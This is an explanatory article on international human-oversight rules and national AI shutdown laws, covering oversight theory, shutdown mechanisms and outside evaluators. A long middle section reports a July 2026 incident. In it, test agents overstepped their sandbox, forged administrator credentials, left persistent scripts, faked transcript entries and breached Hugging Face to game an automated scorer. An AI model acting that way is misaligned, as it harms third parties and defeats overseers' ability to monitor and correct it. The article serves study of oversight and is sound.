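# International rules on human oversight of advanced AI, and national laws for shutting AI systems down

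## What human oversight and shutdown powers are

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that identified people can understand what an AI system does, intervene in it and stop it. A shutdown mandate is a law that requires AI developers to be able to shut down their systems, lets a government order a shutdown, or both. The press usually calls it a "kill switch" law. Both are ways to keep people in charge of the most capable AI systems, but they require different things of different people, and a country can have one without the other. Public debate often confuses the two.

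### Basic terms

Most of the proposals concern general-purpose AI, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, so an unchanged model can lose that status when developers build better ones.

Developers create a model by training it on large amounts of data. What the model learns is stored as numbers called model weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model on suitable computers. Some developers keep the weights private and sell access to the model over the internet. Others publish the weights. Anyone can download and run these open-weight models, and the developer cannot switch off other people's copies.

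Inference means running a trained model to produce outputs or actions. Training and inference both use compute, the processing power of specialised chips. Engineers count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. Bengio and colleagues describe how developers now also improve results by letting a model use more compute on intermediate steps before it answers. An operator can therefore weaken a system by cutting its compute, without turning it off.

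An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment, to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. One model can power thousands of agents at once, so "stopping the AI" may mean stopping one agent, stopping all of them, or withdrawing the model.

Loss of control occurs when an AI system pursues aims that its developer or operator did not intend and they cannot reliably correct it. If a system misbehaves but stops when its operator tells it to, it has malfunctioned, and the operator still has control.

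### Capability, order and oversight

Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, gives the usual press definition of a kill switch: a mechanism to shut down or disable AI systems if they develop a glitch or act on their own in unsafe or illegal ways. It might be an emergency shutdown that a person operates, or a control that cuts off a system's internet access. The definition does not specify who must build the mechanism, who may order its use, or who monitors the system in the meantime.

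Shutdown capability is a developer's technical ability to slow, suspend or stop a system. A company can have or lack this ability whatever the law requires. AI systems have no single off switch like a factory's emergency button, because they run in many data centres across the world, with backup systems meant to keep them working through an outage (The Indian Express, 2026).

A shutdown order is a binding government instruction to use that capability. It requires an official with legal authority and, usually, a trigger, which is an event or finding that the law requires before the official may act. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, would let the government issue such orders and require developers to maintain the capability. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order on its own servers, without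 giving the government direct access to them, and that officials could begin with a milder step such as limiting access or reducing compute. An order is therefore only as effective as the company's capability to carry it out. If a company has the capability but no government can order it to act, the company alone decides whether to shut the system down.

Human oversight is continuous. *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) defines it as the capacity to monitor, interpret and, when required, intervene in the operation of a complex system. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) describes the daily work as checking outputs, asking for explanations, spotting failures and unsafe states, and taking over manually when the system breaks down. Stopping the system is the last step and depends on the earlier ones, because somebody has to notice the behaviour and understand what it means before anybody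 can decide to end it.

Human oversight requires more than a person's presence. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish two roles a person can have. The person is a "gate" if the computer acts only after they approve, and a "switch" if it will act unless they veto it in time. Baum and Laux argue that the human oversight laws require is the switch kind, and that the person must be prepared and able to intervene effectively. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists four things this ability requires: good enough evidence to judge by, enough time to weigh it, the authority to step in, and a practical means of changing what happens. A shutdown capability provides a means and a shutdown order provides authority, but neither provides evidence or time.

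### A duty between states and a power within one

Governments can pursue these aims in two ways. One is for states to agree on a standing duty of human oversight. Each state would then have to ensure that developers and operators under its jurisdiction keep people able to understand, correct and stop their systems at all times, without an emergency or other event having to trigger the duty. Such a duty needs the consent of every state it binds, and it needs verification, which is a way for one party to check that another is complying.

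Alternatively, one state can pass a law that gives its own officials an emergency power. This is quicker, since no foreign government has to agree, and it can produce a decision within a crisis, but the law has limited reach abroad. In the magazine Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a US think tank that favours free markets, argues that a US law would put American companies at a disadvantage because "American law does not govern Chinese systems or global systems". The same limit affects safety, since a US official cannot compel a foreign developer with no presence in the United States. Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, drew a different lesson in September 2026, when he called on the United States and other democracies to attempt coordination with authoritarian governments, above all China, according to The Indian Express.

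The two routes overlap, so the choice is how much to rely on each. A national law that requires developers to maintain a shutdown capability also imposes a narrow standing duty, and an international agreement could require every member state to give an official an emergency power.

Human oversight is only part of what global AI governance has to deal with, and even a perfect agreement on it would leave most of the other problems unresolved. Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as effects on the labour market. Some of these harms can occur while the operator fully controls the system, as when a fraudster uses AI to write scam messages. A system that displaces workers may also be doing exactly what its operator wants. The Bletchley Declaration, which followed an AI safety summit in Britain in 2023, named human rights,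 fairness, accountability and privacy alongside problems of control. In a foreword to the report by Bengio and colleagues, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw adds fair access to compute and data.

### The Hugging Face attack of July 2026

Shutdown laws became a higher political priority after a security breach at Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, describes how a system of autonomous AI agents carried out the entire intrusion. Hugging Face did not yet know whose model powered the agents, but on July 21 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced that the models were its own.

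OpenAI had been testing how well the agents, which ran on several models, could find and exploit security weaknesses. It had switched off the safeguards that normally restrain such behaviour so that the results would show the models' full ability. The tests ran in a sandbox, a computing environment that OpenAI had closed off from the internet and its other systems. In most cases, OpenAI intended each agent to work alone.

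In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI traces the first signs of trouble to May, when agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another in an internal software service. An internal team noticed some of this activity late that month, along with cases of forbidden internet access. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the security test, and on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On July 5, after heavy agent traffic had knocked out the internal service, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. The responders took the service offline and tightened its controls, and testing resumed on July 7. The leaders who handled that response did not understand that agents had been communicating with one another, or why it mattered.

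From July 8 agents built a new message board and again found a way onto the internet. The best account of what followed is by three outside researchers, two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count roughly 1,200 agents on the board. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

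The compromise of Hugging Face's systems lasted from July 11 to July 13. According to OpenAI, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents tampered with the public models and datasets on its platform.

According to the investigators, many agents had received tasks that they could not solve. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from that group. Agents began looking for a general way to fool the automated scorer, and Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. The scorer did not perform the check that they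 were trying to defeat, so the effort did not improve their results.

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself, using AI-assisted monitoring. It closed the weaknesses that the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement. When its staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions with commercial AI models, the providers' safety filters blocked the material, so the staff used an open-weight model on their own hardware. Open-weight models can therefore help defenders respond to an attack, even if they are also a gap in a shutdown law.

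OpenAI was slower. Between July 13 and July 19, agents targeted the company's own research infrastructure, where they were able to read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An alert on July 19 led staff to investigate and begin stopping the test runs. On July 20 they linked the activity to Hugging Face, informed that company and took the first containment measures. In a July 28 update, OpenAI (2026) added that it had deactivated and encrypted the internal research model involved and restricted researchers' access to it.

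OpenAI had a shutdown capability but failed to use it for three weeks after the June alert. It lacked oversight, because the people who could have stopped the runs did not understand what they were seeing. A government order would hardly have made up for this, since OpenAI did not link its agents to the attack until July 20, a week after the compromise of Hugging Face had ended.

This reading relies on OpenAI's own account. The outside investigators took no payment, and they write that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they agreed with OpenAI to look only at the agents' behaviour, mostly between July 7 and July 13. Greenblatt's shorter summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), notes that the investigation did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or the quality of its internal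 investigation. The evidence on what the agents did is therefore much stronger than the evidence on why nobody stopped them.

People also disagree about what kind of event it was. Thierer describes a system "that was directed to do something, and then did it". He is right that OpenAI had asked its models to break into software, but it had not asked them to break into Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues found agents that recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, has dismissed the kill switch debate because, he argues, AI systems cannot yet seize computers and resist shutdown. Giella reports that he would rather see mandatory monitoring. The July events support his preference for monitoring but cast some doubt on his reassurance. OpenAI did regain control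 once its staff acted, but the secrets that agents could read by then included credentials from OpenAI's security monitoring tool. On the definition above, the agents clearly pursued aims that OpenAI did not intend, but it is doubtful that OpenAI had become unable to correct them.

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, without waiting for the investigations, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) cites the attack as a reason for the bill and attributes the attack to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's models. Greenblatt later estimated that this model accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. The attack came mainly from the internal research model, which OpenAI never meant to release. The bill might well not apply to the attack, because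 it covers systems that companies offer to others and, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out, excludes incidents that occur in structured testing.

More proposals followed. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) lists several bills from both parties and links the surge to the attack in particular. Anthropic and Meta helped keep attention on the subject by disclosing, within weeks, that their own models had also hacked real systems during testing. On September 18, California Governor Gavin Newsom told a new expert panel to consider a kill switch for advanced AI, about two years after he vetoed a state bill that would have required one.

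## What effective human oversight requires

In June 2026, OpenAI's staff received an alert about agents in a security test, investigated it and let the run continue. This was human oversight in a formal sense, but whether such oversight protects anyone depends on what the overseers know, what they can do and whether they want to do it.

### Four conditions for an effective overseer

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) starts from the premise that the purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. It argues that an overseer is effective if and only if that person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

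Causal power means the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A person working beside a factory robot may need a stop button. For a program that ranks university applicants, the freedom to disregard its ranking may be enough. Somebody who can only watch lacks causal power, as does somebody with only "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button or a complaints channel that nobody reads.

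Epistemic access means that the overseer knows enough about what the system is doing, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. This knowledge doesn't have to be perfect. Logs and explanations of outputs improve it, while a deadline of a few seconds can eliminate it.

An overseer has self-control if they can choose any course of action open to them and follow it through. Drunkenness, lack of sleep or the job itself can take this away. Sterz and colleagues give the example of monitoring a fleet of self-driving vehicles, which is so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders.

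An overseer has fitting intentions when they want to reduce the risks, with due regard for other interests. Conflicting roles can undermine these intentions, for example when a personnel manager must both hire the strongest candidates and guard against unfair selection. Accountability may make overseers pay closer attention, since they expect to have to justify their decisions, but it may also discourage them from overriding a bad output if doing so means filing a report.

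One definition of effective oversight requires an overseer to have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. The first three together make a person morally responsible for the outcome, so the definition can be shortened to moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. An organisation that appoints an overseer without giving them those three things can therefore blame that person for outcomes they could not control. People in that position seem to sense this. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally linked to a drone crash, than participants who had one. The experiment's finding concerns how people felt and does not show how much worse they would perform.

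By these standards, OpenAI's staff had causal power in the summer of 2026 but lacked epistemic access. Their intentions are harder to judge from outside, but a developer's on-call staff work alongside colleagues who want the test finished. Sterz and colleagues describe this kind of role conflict.

All four conditions can be met to different degrees, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately do not say how much of each is enough. When a law requires effective oversight, someone has to decide. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, requires that people can "effectively" oversee high-risk systems.

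### Tracking and tracing

An older account starts from the whole system instead of the person watching it. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) responds to the debate over autonomous weapons and the fear of a "responsibility gap", in which a machine does harm and no person is answerable. It sets out two necessary conditions for meaningful human control. Under the tracking condition, the system must be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. Under the tracing condition, the system's actions must be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and operation.

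A system can meet one condition without the other. A landmine cannot tell a soldier from a child, so it fails tracking even when the army knows who laid it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also failed tracking, because they recognised that the attack was outside their task and carried on. Tracing is less clear. OpenAI's staff launched the agents and chose to switch off their safeguards, so there were people to hold answerable, but none of them had foreseen or understood what the agents went on to do.

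The tracking condition shows that oversight depends on how developers train and restrict a system as well as on who oversees it, which the four conditions for an individual can obscure. If a system does not respond to its operators' reasons, even an ideal overseer can do little except stop it repeatedly.

### Approving actions, supervising, and deciding on use

People can exercise control at different points, and the four conditions are easier to meet at some than at others.

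A person can approve each action before it happens, which engineers call having a human in the loop. This gives the overseer the most causal power, since the system can't act without approval. But the system can then work only as fast as the person, and a person who approves hundreds of routine requests a day soon stops reading them.

A person can instead supervise a system that acts by itself and have the right to intervene (a human on the loop). Baum and Laux think this is the "switch" that lawmakers had in mind. The system can work at its own speed, but the overseer must notice a problem, understand it and act before it causes harm. Sterz and colleagues point out that if an override is available for only a split second, time pressure deprives the overseer of causal power (the ability to change the outcome) as well as knowledge.

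Finally, people can decide whether to use a system at all, for which purposes and with what access (a human in command). Managers and regulators can take weeks over such a decision, so attention and reaction time matter much less. The weakness of this kind of oversight is that it relies largely on tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make sure test results hold outside the settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, added that results become less reliable as testing moves from a single model to many interacting agents.

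For most uses of AI agents, then, approving every step is impractical, and deciding whether to use an agent relies on uncertain predictions. Supervision has to address the remaining risks, so it matters a great deal how well people can supervise.

### How well human overseers perform

Psychologists have long studied automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for information oneself. Sterz and colleagues stress that it is most likely with machines that work well. If a system is nearly always right, its overseer can rationally attend to other things, and after a long period without bad consequences this becomes what Parasuraman and Manzey call "learned carelessness". Seeing the machine's answer first also distorts judgment. For example, a judge who sees a high predicted risk of reoffending becomes more alert to facts that fit it. One remedy is to show people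 the output only after they have made up their own minds. This is feasible in a court case, but there is no time for it when an agent acts every few seconds.

In a larger test by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some received advice from a system designed to be fair, others from a generic system that discriminated. The professionals were equally likely to follow either, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination by the generic system. The fair system did reduce gender bias, but not bias by nationality.

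An early account of the project by EU Policy Lab (2024) reports that the overseers largely ignored the AI's advice, so automation bias does not seem to explain this result. They seem to have been unable to tell good advice from bad, whether or not they took it. EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

Overseeing hiring and lending decisions is very different from stopping a rogue agent. Discrimination is hard to see in any single decision because it is a pattern across many, whereas a trained person could recognise the individual actions of an agent breaking into another company's servers. But the professionals also had advantages that an agent's supervisor lacks, including a familiar task and full authority to say no.

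### Green's objection, and the replies

Ben Green drew a harsher conclusion from earlier evidence. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that rules of this kind rely on overseers to catch errors, which people do not reliably do. The rules therefore do not prevent the harm, but they do reassure people. An agency can adopt an inaccurate or unfair algorithm, point to the official who reviews its outputs, and avoid both blame when things go wrong and the question of whether to use the algorithm at all. On this argument, an oversight rule can be worse than no rule, because without one the agency would have to defend the algorithm on its merits.

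Sterz and colleagues dispute the evidence, calling the research mixed and citing cases in which operators did find a machine's errors. They also describe a design in which the machine proposes a set of answers that has a guaranteed probability of containing the correct one. The machine proceeds if the set holds one answer, and a person chooses if it holds several. This raised the combined accuracy of person and machine on certain tasks. But the method requires a fixed list of possible answers, which an agent loose on a computer network does not have.

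Others reply that catching errors is only part of the purpose of oversight. *Better together*, an article on the AI Act, links oversight to fairness, which it takes to include accountability and empathy. HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, examined credit lending and found human judgment indispensable in ambiguous cases. A rejected borrower may reasonably want a person to answer for the decision, even if that person is no more accurate than the software.

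These replies show that oversight can be worth having, but they do less to answer Green's point about the burden of proof. That point seems to me the stronger part of his case, and it also applies to frontier models. A developer could release agents whose actions nobody can follow and cite its monitoring team as the safeguard. Green's remedy, as Sterz and colleagues summarise it, is to demand evidence that people can oversee a system before any rule relies on them to do so. A developer could produce such evidence by planting known violations in a test run and measuring how many its staff catch and how quickly.

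### The problem of scale

Even excellent overseers have limited time. In the July 2026 incident, Wijk and colleagues counted over 70,000 messages and files among about 1,200 agents. One person spending a minute on each would need about 1,170 hours, or 29 forty-hour weeks, to read them all. Most of this traffic appeared within about five days. To keep up, OpenAI would have needed about ten people reading around the clock, or about 30 people working eight-hour shifts, and more at the peak on July 11.

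One minute is also too little time. The investigators found the messages difficult to interpret without extensive context, which was in roughly 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions. Many of these were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). If the transcripts averaged only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, reading them all at 250 words a minute would take 65,000 hours, or about 31 years of full-time work.

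During their six days on site, the three investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents, which used roughly $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One agent missed a large amount of data, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reviewing. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. Even so, they judged that they could not have done the work in the time without AI.

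An overseer who cannot read everything can read a random sample, which works well for common behaviour. By the afternoon of July 11, roughly 60% of the items on the message board concerned the attack, so reading a handful would have revealed it. If a fraction *p* of messages shows some behaviour, the probability that a random sample of *n* messages contains at least one example is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A sample of 300, which takes five hours to read, has a 95% chance of including behaviour found in one message in a hundred. For behaviour found in one message in 10,000, the chance falls to 3%. Sampling is therefore least likely to catch an incident at its start, when stopping the incident would do the most good. Overseers must also know that the messages exist, which OpenAI's leaders did not in early July.

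Automated monitoring can check every message, but staff must review the alerts it raises. A monitor might read 70,000 messages, of which 70 are dangerous, catch 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flag 1% of the rest. Staff would then receive about 760 alerts, of which only 63, or one in twelve, would be real. At ten minutes each, reviewing the alerts would take about 127 hours. The five-hour random sample brings the total to 132 hours, so three or four people could do in a week what would otherwise take 29. The monitor would still miss seven dangerous messages, and staff who see eleven false alarms for every real one will be tempted to dismiss real alerts too.

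These figures are only illustrative, and real monitors face systems that may try to evade them. METR reported in October 2026 that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found new vulnerabilities. The records can also be false. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed contained entries that agents had deliberately faked, although all the fakes they found were small and obvious.

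An alert helps only if it reaches somebody who can judge it and act on it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a proposal for companies to log every incident of misbehaviour and have the most serious ones investigated more deeply, ideally by outsiders. A log might have helped OpenAI's staff connect the warning signs that they handled separately between May and early July. Escalation rules could go further by naming a person with authority to pause a run and setting a deadline after which the run pauses automatically if nobody has cleared the alert. This would interrupt some work, but the pause would not depend on a tired engineer choosing to halt a colleague's experiment.

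Staffing then has to match the number of alerts. If a company runs ten times as many agents with the same monitor, it needs ten times as many investigators, unless it makes the monitor more precise or gives the agents fewer ways to do harm. The design of the job also matters, because people who see no point in their work do it badly. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which grew out of workshops on designing oversight work, recommends roles in which people can develop mastery and see their contribution as meaningful.

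### Embedded outside evaluators

A company's own staff may know enough to oversee its systems and still have reasons to let them run. As a partial remedy, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic on September 12, 2026, to embedding independent evaluators inside the company, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged to do the same that month. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares the idea to bank supervision. Regulators place examiners inside large banks because a large bank understands its own risks better than any outsider can.

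Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". Reuters describes the terms in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may criticise in public without revealing what they cover.

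Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs approval to publish. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should be independent of the company they assess, but Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, directly and already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they examine.

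OpenAI's route was rougher. In October it fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that they believed the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. On November 16 the company announced its programme in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with four organisations taking part:

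| Evaluator | What it will examine at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anybody would detect it |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by trial and reward |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

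Two pilots that embed outside evaluators at OpenAI are short and narrow in scope. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will stay for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week engagement. Apollo Research secured the right to explain publicly what limited its work, but it can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently.

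Critics say this falls well short of Altman's promise. In the NPR report *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but objects that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. That seems the most serious gap, because in June and July the company's internal practices failed as much as its models did.

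Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. He notes that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners.

On the four conditions, METR's staff at Anthropic should have good epistemic access and fewer conflicts of interest than employees do, but their causal power is weak. Reuters reports that the terms allow them to investigate and publish. A damning report might persuade a company or a government to act, but Anthropic still decides whether to stop a model.

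## How an AI system is shut down

A developer or a government can stop an AI system at several levels, from one user's account down to the chips that run the model. Restricting accounts or capabilities is quick and affects few people. Acting on data centres or chips reaches more copies of a model, including some that its developer does not control, but also interrupts unrelated work. The times in this table are rough estimates, counted from the decision to act.

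| Step | Who can act | How fast | What keeps running | How the system restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block an account | The developer, or a company that resells the model | Seconds to minutes | The model, for every other user | Staff review the case and unblock the user |
| Disable a capability | The developer | Minutes for a tool such as web access, weeks for a skill that needs retraining | The rest of the model | The developer restores the tool or adds a better filter |
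| Stop inference | The developer, and cloud companies that host the model | Minutes to hours | The developer's other models | The developer reloads the weights and readmits users |
| Halt agents at work | Whoever runs the agents, or owns the systems they use | Minutes if their location is known, otherwise days | Programs and accounts that the agents set up elsewhere | The operator removes these, changes passwords and starts new agents |
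| Stop training | The developer | Minutes | Released models | Training continues from the last saved version |
| Cut off servers or a data centre | The cloud company or the site's operator | Minutes to hours | Copies in other data centres | The operator restores power and reloads the software |
| Disable chips | Whoever holds the keys to the control | Unknown, as no working system exists | Chips without the control | The holder of the keys enables the chips again |

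### Graduated responses

A developer whose only option is a full shutdown will hesitate to use it. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) therefore proposes a graduated set of responses, adapted from cybersecurity and from an earlier list of safety controls by Shevlane and colleagues. The AI Kill Switch Act includes a shorter set, with throttling and suspension as alternatives to shutdown.

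The proposal sorts responses into five groups. A developer can restrict users by blocking suspects or admitting only those on an approved list. It can limit how often people use the model, for example by capping prompts per hour. It can restrict capabilities by filtering outputs, by shortening the text the model can process at once, or by letting the model answer questions but not carry out tasks. It can forbid high-stakes uses. It can also shut the model down, which can range from withdrawing it from the market to destroying it.

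Developers can combine these steps. O'Brien and colleagues recommend a low threshold of evidence for mild steps, such as filtering, and a high one for shutdown. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within 16 hours of release and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many users depended on either. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will be slower to withdraw models that other businesses have built products on.

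Some responses have to be automatic because people would be too slow. In 2012 a software fault cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour. If a model is about to output instructions for a new pathogen, a filter must block the text before the user sees it. But an automatic rule covers only the dangers that somebody foresaw, so staff also need the power to act when no alarm has gone off.

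One of the paper's invented scenarios shows how the two kinds of trigger work together. At one in the morning, a model with internet access starts hijacking other users' requests to gain computing power. Once more than 3% of answers draw complaints, an automatic rule cuts off everyone except a short list of essential customers. Those customers keep getting nonsense, and by five o'clock the security team has concluded that somebody has hacked the service. The head of the team shuts the model down without waking the chief executive, and the team later discovers that the model itself had caused the problem. The partial restriction limits the damage while staff investigate, but it leaves a dangerous system running.

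### Withdrawing a released model

In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, which it had just released to the public, and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of trusted partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), an order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 that barred all foreign nationals from both models, including the company's own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everybody. Its other models kept running.

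The government had asked for a restriction on some users, but the developer withdrew the model entirely because it lacked the data to do anything narrower. An order to block users in one industry or region would have the same result if the developer could not identify them. Customers of apps built on a model are especially hard to identify, since the model's developer may deal only with the company that made the app. A graduated response therefore requires developers to set up identity checks and customer records in advance, which reduces users' privacy.

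Restarting took much longer than stopping. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a staged return. Selected US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved it on June 26. The government lifted the order on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services worldwide the next day, 19 days after the withdrawal. Access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud platforms was to follow. Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, to block the technique that had prompted the order. The classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

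O'Brien and colleagues want extensive testing before any model is restarted, ideally with outsiders involved, and an extremely high bar for restarting one that has shown it can cause a catastrophe. They also note that commercial contracts often promise a minimum level of service. Unless these contracts make an exception for emergencies, the developer is under pressure to bring a dangerous model back early.

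A model's weights also still exist after it is withdrawn. OpenAI deactivated the model involved in the Hugging Face attack but kept it for restricted research, according to Malwarebytes' *OpenAI explains how its AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026). Investigators need such a copy to find out what went wrong, but as long as it exists, someone can steal it or restart it.

### Agents and training runs

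An agent needs new output from its model for every step, so stopping inference also stops the agent, but it does not undo what the agent has already set up. CyberScoop reports that in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents forged an administrator's credentials for an internal service, created a permanent account there and installed scripts that ran commands as the service. Scripts like these can keep running after every agent has stopped. OpenAI revoked the credentials in early July, but agents were building a new message board within days because the company had removed one route without understanding what the agents were using it for.

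An operator that cannot find an agent can still cut off the tools and passwords the agent relies on. Many organisations seem unready to do even this. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, in which 79% said their organisation had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time, compared with the 60% Kiteworks had forecast. Kiteworks sells security products, so the survey result needs independent confirmation.

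Stopping a training run is technically simple. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so they lose only the work done since the last save. The main drawbacks are idle chips and delay, which can be substantial. In late August, more than a month after the attack, OpenAI was still pausing some model work and delaying its next release, according to Axios. Some training methods also have the model practise as an agent on real software. The first signs of trouble at OpenAI came from training runs of this kind, so a shutdown plan that covers only released products would miss such runs.

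### Data centres and chips

Most large AI deployments run on computers owned by cloud companies. These companies can see who is renting chips and how many, although not necessarily what for, and they can end the service even when the customer is running an open-weight model that its developer cannot control. O'Brien and colleagues suggest identity checks for customers who rent a lot of computing power, such as more than 1,000 chips for three months, and a direct telephone line between cloud companies and law enforcement. Tracing an attack to a particular customer can still require investigation.

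In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) also treat compute as the main point of control. They consider how governments could halt dangerous training or inference worldwide, and rate how ready each measure is. They give high ratings to data centre inspections, tracking of chip shipments and controls at the level of a whole data centre, which means these measures face no technical hurdle. The ratings do not cover political difficulty, which is far greater.

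Barnett and colleagues give controls built into chips a low rating, which they use for measures that lack even a working prototype. Such a chip might report its location or refuse to run a forbidden workload, so it would also help inspectors check that countries comply with an agreement. The controls would be useful for a shutdown because they would go wherever the chip went. But The Indian Express reports that the necessary changes to chip design could take years, since engineers would have to make them without reducing performance. Chips already in use would not be covered until their owners replaced them.

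### Copies beyond the developer's control

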